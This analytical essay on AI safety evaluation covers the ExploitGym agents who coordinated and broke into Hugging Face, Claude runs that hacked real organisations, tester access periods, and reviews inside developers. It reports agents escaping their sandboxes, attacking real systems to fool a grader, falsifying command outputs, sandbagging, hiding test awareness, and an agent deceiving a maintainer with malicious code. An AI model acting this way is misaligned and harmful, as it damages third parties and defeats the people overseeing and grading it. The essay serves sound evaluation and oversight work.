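The setup may also have encouraged the agent to invent the phone number, because the researchers had told it that they would count avoidable requests for help, which gave it a reason not to ask. They argue that telling the agent about the evaluation didn't undermine the capability result, because publishing an app shows that an agent is able to do it.

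An open-world evaluation lets testers look for unforeseen behaviour much more broadly than a graded exercise does, but they see only what the agent does while pursuing one goal. They will almost never see a behaviour that occurs in one run in a thousand. Letting an agent act in the real world is also risky, so Kapoor and colleagues isolated theirs on a virtual machine, checked on it daily and left the final decision to publish the app to a person. A test of hacking ability would need much stricter limits.

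### What happened at Hugging Face

On July 7, 2026, OpenAI began a series of ExploitGym runs with tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. The next day, according to Wijk and colleagues, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible left a request for help on a shared internal service. Other agents soon found the request and replied. About 1,200 agents eventually joined this improvised message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The agents exploited flaws in the shared service to reach the internet, then used exposed login credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's systems to break in.

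Impossible tasks were a large part of the cause. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says no model has solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one.

The agents already knew how to generate the flags. But they had been told that only an attack through the intended flaw would count, and they wrongly inferred from the ExploitGym paper that a grader would read their transcripts to check. OpenAI emphasises that the agents were looking for solutions online. Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the grader worked, so that they could fool it.

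After the attack began, more than 90% of the 533 agents then active on the message board quickly joined in. Their written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but expected it to help the group. This is evidence about propensity as well as capability, because OpenAI had not asked any of them to attack a real company.

The agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and July 13. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, without knowing who was responsible. On July 19, OpenAI detected suspicious activity by agents inside its own systems that was not part of the attack on Hugging Face. It connected this activity with Hugging Face on July 20 and disclosed its models' role on July 21. Without the activity inside its own systems, OpenAI might have taken longer to make the connection.

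### Why a check of the release candidate could have missed it

A developer's release tests normally cover the model it plans to release. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. It was similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI had trained it to be highly persistent and to work with other agents. OpenAI reviewed that training after the incident and found that the model had cheated more often as training went on. The model had also increasingly probed the systems around it, and training had sometimes rewarded it for doing so.

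The attack also depended on many agents sharing one service. If only one agent in 10,000 would start a message board, a tester who ran 100 separate agents would almost certainly not see it. In an experiment with tens of thousands of agents, at least one would probably start a board, and others could then find it and join. An agent tested alone would also have had no messages to answer and no shared credentials to use.

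GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI did release, accounted for the other 5% or so of the attacking agents, so a test that ran many copies of Sol in the same environment might have revealed some of this behaviour. The test would have needed the right conditions, including long runs, because agents were more likely to join the message board the longer they worked. OpenAI had allowed some of them far more tokens than its products do.

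Testing Sol as customers use it would probably have shown even less. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that its product's scaffold and standing instructions could reduce the rate at which models compromised outside systems more than a hundredfold. If a model did this in 5% of research runs, it might do it in 0.05% of runs with the product's settings. A tester who ran the model 1,000 times with those settings would have a 61% chance of never seeing the behaviour. The lower rate is good for customers, but it is a poor guide to the risk inside the company, where researchers ran the models without those protections.

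### What different searches have found

Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic began searching the records of its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude had broken into the real systems of three organisations. The earliest case dated from April. Neither of the two organisations Anthropic had managed to contact had noticed the break-ins.

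These incidents differed from OpenAI's in that Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, which provided the test environment, had left the connection open. Anthropic considers this closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. But Claude Opus 4.7 carried on in all four of its runs after recognising that the target was real. Claude Mythos 5 at one point suspected it was on the real internet, then reasoned that it was in a simulation after all. A newer research model stopped when it found evidence that its target was real.

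Anthropic found all three incidents by the day after the review began, although some of the evidence had been in its records for about three months. OpenAI's disclosure had told it what to look for. The main methods of search compare as follows:

| Method | What it has found | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended probing | Seven of ten planted behaviours in Anthropic's 2025 experiment | Planted behaviours may be easier or harder to find than real ones |
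| Reading transcripts | Anthropic's three real break-ins; the invented phone number | Too many transcripts for people to read |
| Simulated deployment | Sol exceeding its instructions in about one in 400 coding tasks from OpenAI's employees | Mostly repeats ways in which people already use models |
| Monitoring after release | A GPT-5.4 misbehaviour about 21 times as common as OpenAI had forecast | Users may already have suffered harm |

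Only the experiments with planted behaviours give a detection rate, because in the other cases nobody knows what was in the model. Anthropic's review shows that reading transcripts can find serious incidents, but it doesn't show what share of incidents this method finds.

The methods also cover different situations. A prober can invent a situation that no user has yet created, but it may not be realistic. Simulated deployment is more realistic because it starts from real use, but this limits it to the kinds of situations users have already created. Replaying conversations between one user and one model could not have shown OpenAI how thousands of agents would behave together. Monitoring can catch new behaviour in new conditions, but only as it happens or afterwards.

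Reading transcripts works with any of these methods, and its main limit is scale. Two METR staff members and Redwood Research's chief scientist (Wijk and colleagues) spent six days at OpenAI and analysed about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. They used about $400,000 worth of computing to have GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. Sol made mistakes that took them some time to notice, and it often adopted the point of view of the agents in the transcripts. It was also one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

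The records were not completely reliable, because in about 7% of the transcripts agents had falsified what some of their commands did or returned. The cases the investigators found were small experiments that were easy to spot and aimed at the automated grader, not at people. More careful falsification would have been harder to detect. The agents' reasoning was more useful evidence, because they discussed their plans openly and showed little interest in disguising their thoughts.

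Better monitoring during the tests might have caught the attack much earlier. OpenAI's coding product can have a second model review any action that needs special permission. OpenAI did not use this system during the ExploitGym runs, but when it later ran the system on a sample of the attack transcripts, the system flagged most of the dangerous actions.

### Warnings before the attack

An OpenAI spokesperson called the incident "unprecedented", as Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details about how the Hugging Face* (2026) reports. Its scale probably was, but its main elements had appeared in the previous two months. OpenAI's own account includes these warnings:

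| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| May 8 | An agent with an impossible training task tried to reach the internet through the shared service and failed |
| May 12–13 | Agents in training began to leave one another notes there |
| Around May 26 | Agents reached the internet, and an internal team noticed both the notes and some unauthorised access |
| June 27 | Staff traced a security alert to ExploitGym agents that were using the service as a message board and to reach other parts of the network |
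| July 4–5 | Agents' heavy use made the service unavailable, and staff found that agents had gained administrator control of it |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests after making several fixes |

The clearest warning came on June 27, two weeks before agents broke into Hugging Face. Staff knew by then that agents were communicating and moving beyond their own environments, but the on-call team advised that the run did not need to stop. In early July, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not understand why the message board mattered. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, it could have responded sooner to some of the early signals.

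Warnings had also come from outside. ExploitGym's creators had estimated that 30–40% of its target programs were impossible to attack through the intended flaw. METR had found that Sol cheated unusually often. Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) notes that AI safety researchers had warned of such incidents for years.

These signals are easier to interpret now than they were at the time. OpenAI found much of the relevant training behaviour only by searching millions of past runs once it knew what to look for. It responded to the July 5 discovery by blocking the flaw that agents had used, but the agents then found another. It would have been very hard to predict that 700 agents would attack Hugging Face in particular.

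OpenAI could have prevented that without predicting it. A rule to stop any run when agents leave their assigned environment would have applied on June 27. It would sometimes interrupt harmless experiments, and agents with impossible tasks might trigger it often. But it would have required OpenAI to find out why agents were leaving their environments before launching tens of thousands more.

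## Published records of how much time and access outside testers had

Outside testers had little chance to see the early warnings at OpenAI, because developers have usually given them a model only in the last weeks before its release. The length of that period is public for some models, which helps a reader judge how much the testers could have found, and so how far to trust a clean result.

### Disclosed access periods

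Michael Chen, writing as miclchen, collected these testing periods in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, mostly by quoting developers' system cards and testers' reports. Chen used Claude Opus 4.6 for the research, corrected the results after spot checks, and advises readers to consult the originals. The shortest period listed is three working days for AISI, which Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 confirms.

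Most of the figures published since then come from METR. It had ten business days of access to Claude Mythos 5.1 (METR, 2026) and the same to Claude Opus 5.5 (METR, 2026). It did not say how long it had to test Claude Mythos 5 (METR, 2026), and for GPT-5.6 Sol it listed what OpenAI had provided but not for how long. For Claude Mythos 5.2, it gave a date for its observations but not how long the testing lasted (METR, 2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* cites a Financial Times report that AISI did not receive Claude Mythos 5.1 before launch, a first for a major model.

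| Model and release | Outside tester | Published period |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | about a week |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | three weeks |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | AISI and Apollo Research | under a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | two weeks |
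| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation | 8 days |
| Claude Mythos 5, June 2026 | METR | not stated |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | METR | not stated |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | METR | 10 business days |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | AISI | none before release, as The Next Web relays |
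| Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | METR | 10 business days |
| Claude Mythos 5.2, November 2026 | METR | not stated |

In July, some testers said they were getting days where they had once had weeks, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). The table neither confirms nor refutes this. METR's periods rose from about one week to three, then fell to two. AISI's went from under a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 to eight days with Opus 4.5, then three working days with Opus 4.6. AISI's figures may not be comparable, because the three days covered tests of whether Opus 4.6 would sabotage safety research, and AISI may have spent other time on other dangers.

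Some testing periods have been much longer. According to Michael Chen's list, OpenAI's outside red-teamers had access to successive versions of GPT-4o from early March 2024, about two and a half months before its launch. That period covers the whole programme, though, and nobody has published how long any one tester had.

The missing periods could bias the list either way. Testers have a reason to mention short periods, which excuse shallow results, and developers have a reason to advertise long ones. One piece of evidence suggests that the missing periods are not much longer than the published ones. The Future of Life Institute (2025) recorded that one developer, which had worked with both the British and American government institutes, had given outsiders continuous access before release for between two and three weeks at the longest.

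### Access time is not working time

The length of an access period is only a loose guide to testing time, because it includes weekends and often waiting. SecureBio had access to GPT-5.5 for eight days, from April 2 to April 9, of which six were weekdays. US government testers had a one-week window with Claude Opus 4.5 and reported at least two or three days of red-teaming within it. The time between first access and launch is an even looser guide, since testers need to finish early enough for the developer to use their findings.

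Limits on use can matter as much as the dates. Axios reports that testers often share a single connection to the model and soon reach its usage cap, which is a serious problem for long tasks. GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours to solve AISI's Zero Energy network. Ten attempts of that length would take nearly 18 days if a tester ran them continuously, one at a time, but less than two days if the tester had enough capacity to run them all at once.

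### What fills ten working days

Before any measurement, testers have to connect their scaffold to the new model and check that its tools work. They then do a trial run to find broken tasks, such as one with a missing file or a scoring program that rejects a correct answer. Next, they work on elicitation using practice tasks. After that, they can start the main runs, repeat them to reduce the role of chance, and read the transcripts for cheating, refusals and easily fixed failures. The developer usually checks the write-up too, which adds time. OpenAI, for example, reviews outside assessors' detailed work for confidentiality and accuracy before they publish it.

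The budget below is an example with invented figures for a small team that already has its tasks and scaffold.

| Work | With 5 days | With 10 days | With 20 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting up | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Trial run and repairs | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Elicitation | 0.5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| Main runs and repeats | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Reading transcripts | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| New experiments to follow up surprises | 0 | 0 | 3 |
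| Writing up and developer's review | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |

When time is short, testers cut follow-up experiments first, because they can't plan them until the first results are in. They cut elicitation next, then the reading of transcripts. A team can't skip the setup or the report, so halving the testing period from ten days to five cuts the time for elicitation, runs and reading from six days to two. These cuts make false negatives more likely, but a hurried team can still score every task, and its report may look much the same as one from a longer test.

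In AISI's exercise with deliberately sandbagging models, the detecting team had the equivalent of ten working days for three people. It missed one sandbagging model because it ran out of time to train the models on hacking exercises.

METR has adapted to short periods by testing less. For Claude Mythos 5, it ran 38 of its hardest software tasks to try to quickly establish an upper bound on the model's abilities. The model solved too many of them for METR to establish one, and METR said it would need to develop more hard tasks. It concluded, based partly on earlier trends and information from Anthropic, that Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully automate research projects lasting several weeks.

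For Mythos 5.1, METR's own tests became a supplement to other evidence. METR relied mainly on Anthropic's scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, an interview with an employee, and what it already knew about earlier models. This was a sensible use of ten days, since no outside team could run 212 benchmarks properly in that time. But METR's conclusion therefore depends on how well Anthropic elicited the model's capabilities and on Anthropic's honesty, two of the things an outside test is supposed to check.

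New tests are hard to build during the access period, so testers need money and time beforehand. For example, Axios reports that a client asked EquiStamp, a testing company, for a harder version of a cybersecurity benchmark, based on serious flaws nobody had published. EquiStamp's chief executive said that one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000 and that the company would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments.

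Developers' own teams are also short of time. Anthropic used Opus 4.6 extensively to repair the software that was testing it, and says it did so "under time pressure". A misaligned model could in principle have used this access to distort its own results. Anthropic found no sign of this and thought the risk was low, but warned that hurried teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand.

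### When Apollo gave no verdict

Apollo Research received a first checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on Saturday, January 24, 2026, and a second on Monday, January 26. Anthropic released the model on February 5. There were eight full weekdays between that weekend and the release, but Apollo has indicated that it had less time than the dates suggest.

Apollo's preliminary tests found no extreme misalignment, but the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo gave no formal assessment. Apollo would have needed significant time to develop the necessary experiments. In their joint summary, Apollo and Anthropic say the testing should not count as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

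Without that sentence, a reader could easily have taken "no extreme misalignment" for a pass. Apollo's decision kept a weak result from looking strong, but it also left the public without a judgement.

AISI handled a similar problem differently. After its three days, it reported finding no sabotage of safety research in its tests, but gave reasons not to rely on this result. Opus 4.6 might sabotage work very rarely, or only when confident of escaping detection, and AISI had tried a limited number of scenarios. The model also mentioned being tested in only 2.3% of interactions, compared with about 11% for the two previous Claude models AISI tested. Yet when AISI showed Opus 4.6 two conversations and asked which was a test, it answered correctly 80% of the time, more often than either earlier model.

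The two testers used different scenarios, so their findings on how often the model mentioned tests don't contradict each other. The findings do suggest that when Opus 4.6 didn't mention a test, this was poor evidence that it hadn't recognised it. Apollo could have designed better experiments with more days, but extra time might not have been enough. Suppressing the model's awareness of being tested, as Anthropic did, requires access to the model's internals.

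### The version tested and the version released

Developers often keep training a model while outsiders test it. METR tested an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5, and SecureBio had access to two pre-release checkpoints of GPT-5.5. METR observed an early checkpoint of Claude Mythos 5.2 on September 23 and published its observations 47 days later, on November 9.

The choice of checkpoint might matter, as results for two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview show. The one AISI described in April completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts. A newer one completed it in six of ten, according to AISI's results from May, quoted by Shah (2026) in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. The newer checkpoint also completed Cooling Tower, a second simulated network that no model had solved before, in three of ten attempts.

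The first comparison is weak by itself. If the two checkpoints were equally capable and had nine successes in 20 attempts between them, a gap of three or more would arise by chance about 37% of the time. Cooling Tower gives somewhat stronger evidence. If the earlier checkpoint had also made ten attempts there and failed them all, the chance of all three successes going to the newer one would be about 11% if the two were equally capable. Both results favor the newer checkpoint, so it was probably better, though ten runs can't show by how much. A tester who reported only on the earlier checkpoint would have said that Cooling Tower was beyond Mythos Preview, which would have been wrong a month later.

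Later checkpoints are not always stronger in every area. Anthropic found that some checkpoints of Opus 4.6 did better on chemical and biological tests, and others on hacking or autonomy. For its own assessment, it therefore used the highest score any checkpoint achieved in each area. This helps avoid missing a capability, but an outside tester with only one checkpoint can't do it.

A developer could also switch versions deliberately. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that a developer might gain from showing testers a safe version and selling a more useful one. They suggest giving every version an arbitrary identification number, so that outsiders could compare versions without learning how the developer built them. This would prevent accidental mix-ups, but a dishonest developer could give two models the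 same number. A tester can guard against that by repeating a few tests on the released model and comparing the results. AISI later confirmed that its findings on Opus 4.6 seemed to hold for both the early checkpoint and the final model.

Even this check can fail if a product switches between models. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that independent testers could not readily tell whether Anthropic's most capable type of model or a lesser one was answering under the Fable 5 name. On one benchmark, the product fell back to another model 100% of the time.

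### Three aspects of access

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) treats time, access to the model and information about the model as separate things a tester needs.

Black-box access lets a tester prompt the model and read its output, sometimes including its chain of thought. Grey-box access also lets the tester fine-tune the model and see some of its internals, such as the probability it assigns to each possible next token. White-box access lets the tester inspect and change the model's internal activity and train it however they choose.

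Deeper access, such as access to a model's token probabilities, can save testers time. Suppose a model gives the correct one-letter answer to a question 1% of the time. A tester who samples 100 answers has a 37% chance of never seeing the correct one. If the tester can read the token probabilities, a single query is enough to find that 1% probability.

Charnock and colleagues divide information into four types: the training data, the tools and settings of the released product, the developer's own test results, and its safeguards. Each can help a tester interpret a failure. For example, if a model won't answer questions about a pathogen, its standing instructions may show that the developer told it not to. The failure is then weak evidence that it couldn't answer.

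The paper combines the three aspects into access levels:

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, including earlier checkpoints, a helpful-only version, the chain of thought, and control over safety filters | Broad description of the training data, standing instructions, statements about internal results, details of safeguards | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
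| AL2 | Adds fine-tuning, token probabilities and the safety filters' responses | Adds product settings and detailed testing methods | At least 20 business days | Large improvements in capability |
| AL3 | Adds full access to internals and custom training methods | Adds detailed data composition, full internal reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days | Step changes in capability, or releases that depend on the result |

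Charnock and colleagues thought developers could already provide AL2 without serious security risks. They knew of no outside tester that had received white-box access to a closed frontier model, but they relied on public information and may have missed private arrangements.

A real evaluation can match different levels in different respects. For Mythos 5.1, METR could read the model's reasoning and received many internal results, but it had only half the time that even AL1 requires. The levels are therefore more useful as a checklist than as a single grade, which could obscure a very short testing period if other kinds of access were generous.

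Time and access can only partly make up for each other. A clear summary of the developer's tests can save a tester from repeating them, but thousands of transcripts are of little use to someone with three days to read them. If a hidden behaviour shows up only in the model's internals, a tester who can only send prompts may never find it, even with extra weeks.

### The 20-day standards

The figure of 20 business days comes from two documents published in 2025. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice describes at least that long as appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, says more narrowly that testers often need at least that long when a system is substantially new.

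METR had ten business days with Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, and AISI had three days with Opus 4.6. The testing of GPT-5 came closest to the full 20 business days. METR received its first checkpoint on July 10, 2025, and OpenAI released the model 20 weekdays later, on August 7. But METR delivered its preliminary results on August 1, and there is no public record of whether it kept access until the release.

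A shorter period doesn't prove that a developer broke the Code, because the wording allows exceptions and, as Charnock and colleagues acknowledge, is open to interpretation. An update that barely changes a model may need less testing, especially if the same team recently examined its predecessor. That justification is much weaker for a model such as Mythos 5.1, which METR tested because it might be able to speed up AI research.

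No experiment shows that 20 days is enough. METR's guide sets a goal of one month of elicitation, which is roughly 20 working days, so a team that started from nothing would spend the whole period on elicitation. The standard makes more sense as a minimum for testers who already have working tasks and a scaffold.

### Why developers limit access

Security is the developers' strongest reason for limiting the depth of access. Charnock and colleagues note that token probabilities can help someone work out a model's size and design, and that a malicious tester could use a helpful-only version to plan an attack. Testers who work for several developers might also carry technical knowledge from one to another. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as details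 of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive.

Outside tests can also endanger other people. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that agents took 19 unauthorised actions in AISI's 122 runs that summer, 17 of them involving Mythos 5. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards. One agent tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project and invented identities to persuade a maintainer to accept it. A person rejected the code, and investigators found no real-world harm. Anthropic then paused some outside cyber evaluations while it tightened containment and monitoring. It has not said whether this was why AISI didn't receive Mythos 5.1.

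These are good reasons for careful containment, but they don't explain short testing periods very well. A tester who sends prompts through a monitored connection for 20 days has somewhat more opportunity to cause a leak than one who does so for 10, but most of the risk depends on what the tester can see and do, which the developer can restrict without ending the test early.

Staff time and release dates explain the short periods better. Somebody at the company has to set up the access, answer questions, watch for misuse and review the report. A long test may also delay a launch. METR published its summaries on Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 15 weekdays apart. If each test had run for the 20 weekdays before release, the two would have overlapped, and the same few specialists would have had to do both at once.

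The Frontier Model Forum, in its report on third-party assessments, says that few outside organisations combine skill in testing AI with expertise in a field such as biology. It recommends giving assessors only the information they need and protecting training data and model weights. This is reasonable for protecting secrets, but a developer may not know in advance what a tester will need, especially if the tester is looking for a problem the developer has missed.

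Outside testing before release has mostly been voluntary for developers, and Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that testers "have to stay on their good side". Chan thinks this leads to short testing periods and limited access. A tester who complains publicly about getting only three days may fear being refused access next time.

### Ways to get more from the time

Developers can give deeper access without handing over the weights. A tester can send instructions to the developer's servers, which run the fine-tuning or internal measurements and return only the results. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, combine such technical controls with physical safeguards and confidentiality contracts. They would prefer testers to work on the developer's premises, but considered this unfeasible at the time. Anthropic has since begun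 giving a METR team access close to an employee's.

Testers also have secrets to protect. Bucknall and colleagues warn that a developer can record the questions testers send to its model. If those questions later enter a training set, the next model may score well because it has already seen them. A tester who fears this may withhold their best questions, so better privacy for testers could improve the tests.

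Standard contracts, a named contact at the company and a higher usage limit would save days of negotiation and waiting. Raising the limit is one of the simplest improvements a developer can make, although the computing power costs money.

Starting earlier would help outside testers most. In September 2026, OpenAI said it would let outsiders assess models during training (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*), but it named no partner and set no terms of access. Apollo Research supports early testing partly because a model can cause harm inside a company long before anyone else uses it. But the Frontier Model Forum argues that open-ended assessments are most valuable on a version close to the released one, since an early checkpoint may have faults or abilities that later disappear.

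Testers can meet both concerns by working in two stages, first on an early checkpoint and then on the release candidate. In the ten-day budget above, setup, repairs and elicitation take five days. A team that did this work on the checkpoint could spend most of its time with the release candidate on measurement, transcripts and unexpected results, though it would still have to check that its prompts and settings suited the newer version. Early testing might also reveal a dangerous ability while the developer still had time to change its plans.

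A staged release can let testers continue their work after the first users get a model but before millions of people have it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) says that the company began with a limited preview for a small group of trusted partners, at the American government's request, and planned to make the model generally available in the following weeks. A staged release doesn't protect against harm inside the company or from the partners.

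Publishing the terms of access would take very little effort. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls for evaluators working inside companies to disclose their methods, findings and the nature of their access. The same information would be useful for ordinary tests before release: the first and last day of access, the days worked, the checkpoint, the usage limit and the safeguards in force. For GPT-5, publishing one more date would show whether METR had the full 20 days.

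## Reviews inside the company: what reviewers were shown and could publish

METR could not have learned how OpenAI trained GPT-5 just by using the model, even with 20 full days of access. A tester who can only query a model also can't find out what the developer's own tests showed, whether earlier versions caused incidents, or how closely anyone monitors the model while it works.

Suppose, for example, that a company's monitor covers 60% of internal use and catches 90% of the dangerous actions there. If dangerous actions are spread evenly across internal use, the monitor catches 54% of them. Nobody can work out the monitor's coverage or catch rate by sending prompts to the model.

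Apollo Research cites the argument that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures, controls and norms as on the model itself. Some of the worst risks could arise while only the company's staff are using the model, for instance if a misaligned model tampered with its successor. To assess these risks, a reviewer needs access to the company's records and to people who can explain them.

### Written answers about GPT-5

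In August 2025, METR tried to fill part of the gap with an "assurance checklist", on which OpenAI gave written answers about GPT-5. Such answers can affect how testers interpret results. For example, a tester has more reason to trust a chain of thought that doesn't mention tests if the developer says it never penalised the model for mentioning them. The answers are also on record, so a false one could embarrass the company later.

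The public can't judge how strong OpenAI's answers were. Lucas Sato of METR explained on the forum LessWrong that the published report left out the checklist's specific wording and some longer extracts from the model's reasoning. Sato said none of the redactions (confidential material removed before publication) affected METR's conclusions. The wording still matters because a company gives a stronger assurance by saying it did not do something than by saying it is not aware of having done it.

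An honest answer can also be wrong, because staff can report only what they know. OpenAI discovered much of the training behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack only afterwards, so an employee who filled in a questionnaire a month earlier could have left most of it out in good faith. Like a fixed list of tests, a questionnaire also covers only what the tester thought to include.

### Checking the company's own argument

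Anthropic publishes risk reports in which it argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. METR has reviewed several of these reports with access to material the public doesn't get. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists the material it had for one review in spring 2026: an internal review of the report, some results from Anthropic's monitoring for signs of faster AI research, and the questions from a staff survey. METR also had a version of an earlier report that included five passages Anthropic had removed from the public version.

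Anthropic had cited the survey to support its argument that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. METR (2026) thought the results were little evidence either way, because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". In a survey of 20 people, a mistake like that would move the result by five percentage points.

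More fundamentally, METR objected that Anthropic's argument didn't account for the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before it could automate the work completely. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied only on the evidence in the report. It agreed because of what had emerged since the model's release, including METR's own test results and the absence of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any key field.

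Anthropic was probably right about the risk, but its report did not show this. A company that reaches the right answer with a weak method may use that method again on its next model, when the answer may have changed.

### What reviewers saw in 2026

Four other reviews in 2026 went further inside the companies or dealt with more recent models. Their terms varied a lot:

| Subject and month of publication | Time | What reviewers could see | Company's control over publication | Main conclusion |
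|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents inside four developers (May) | Covered February 16 to March 16 | Internal models, their chains of thought, and non-public information about their use | Each company approved the non-public evidence that appeared | Agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small rogue deployment |
| The Hugging Face attack (August) | Six days at OpenAI | More than 1,000 unredacted transcripts, and staff who answered questions | OpenAI could redact non-public information | Agents attacked mainly for clues about how to fool the grader |
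| Anthropic's case on misalignment (October) | A "relatively lightweight" review | Anthropic's internal risk report only | Anthropic could redact or veto the review, and did neither | Risk was probably low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited |
| The speed of AI research at Anthropic (November) | 11 weeks | Internal scores, computing and staffing data, and about 15 interviews | Anthropic could redact non-public information, and removed most of the key evidence | Models were probably improving about twice as fast as before |

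The May review is the only one of the four that covered several developers. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes it as a pilot involving Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR looked at the risk of a "rogue deployment", which METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes as a set of agents running autonomously without people's knowledge. METR asked whether agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start one. Testing the model can provide evidence about means and, with more difficulty, motive. Opportunity depends on the company's monitoring and security, so METR could not have assessed it from outside.

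METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then approved which non-public evidence METR could publish, according to *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, backlist's copy of METR's own summary. METR said that, apart from redactions noted in the text, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions.

### How the scope of a review limits it

A company can give reviewers broad access and still leave important questions outside the review. At OpenAI, Wijk and colleagues got more than a thousand full transcripts and unusually high usage limits, which let them form their own view of why the agents had attacked Hugging Face. But they focused mostly on July 7 to July 13. Their review did not cover the earlier incidents in training, the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, OpenAI's investigation process, or its plans to fix the problem.

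The public therefore has to rely mainly on OpenAI's account of the warnings in May. Wijk and colleagues also didn't see OpenAI's technical report before publication, so they couldn't check it. Their investigation is much better evidence about what the agents did than about whether OpenAI responded well.

OpenAI's comments went beyond redactions, and in response the investigators made corrections and changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of parts of their report. Most of these changes may have improved it, and the investigators disclosed the process. Still, a reader told only that the company removed nothing important wouldn't know whether its comments had softened anything.

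The October review had much narrower access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the internal version of a report Anthropic had issued in August. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models had been low in July. But they attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities, not to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

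The internal version of the report contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version. These examples led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Reassurance based on limited capabilities also doesn't last long, because each new model weakens the argument that the models are too weak to do much harm. Safeguards may keep the risk low as models improve, provided the safeguards improve too. Jurkovic and colleagues were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk, so the company might not notice when its models were no longer too weak to do much harm.

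Anthropic's right to veto the review is a problem even though Anthropic didn't use it. Suppose reviewers write ten reviews, four of them critical, and companies block two of the critical ones. Readers would see eight reviews and find 25% of them critical, when the true share was 40%. Anthropic let this review be published with its conclusions unchanged, which is some evidence that it doesn't block criticism. Reviewers could remove the doubt by securing the right to announce any veto. Jurkovic and colleagues agreed their terms before Anthropic announced its new arrangements for evaluators, and they expect later reviews to have different terms.

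### Eleven weeks on the speed of research

Reviewers spent the most time on the November assessment. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR put the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people on it from August 12 to October 29. That is around 28 person-weeks, compared with at most 18 person-days in total for the three investigators at OpenAI.

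METR wanted to know whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and by how much. It compared growth on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index since October 2025 with growth from March 2024 to October 2025. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR also learnt when each model became available to most Anthropic employees. With those dates, METR could include models the company never released. An outsider who follows only public releases would miss those models and see progress later than it happened.

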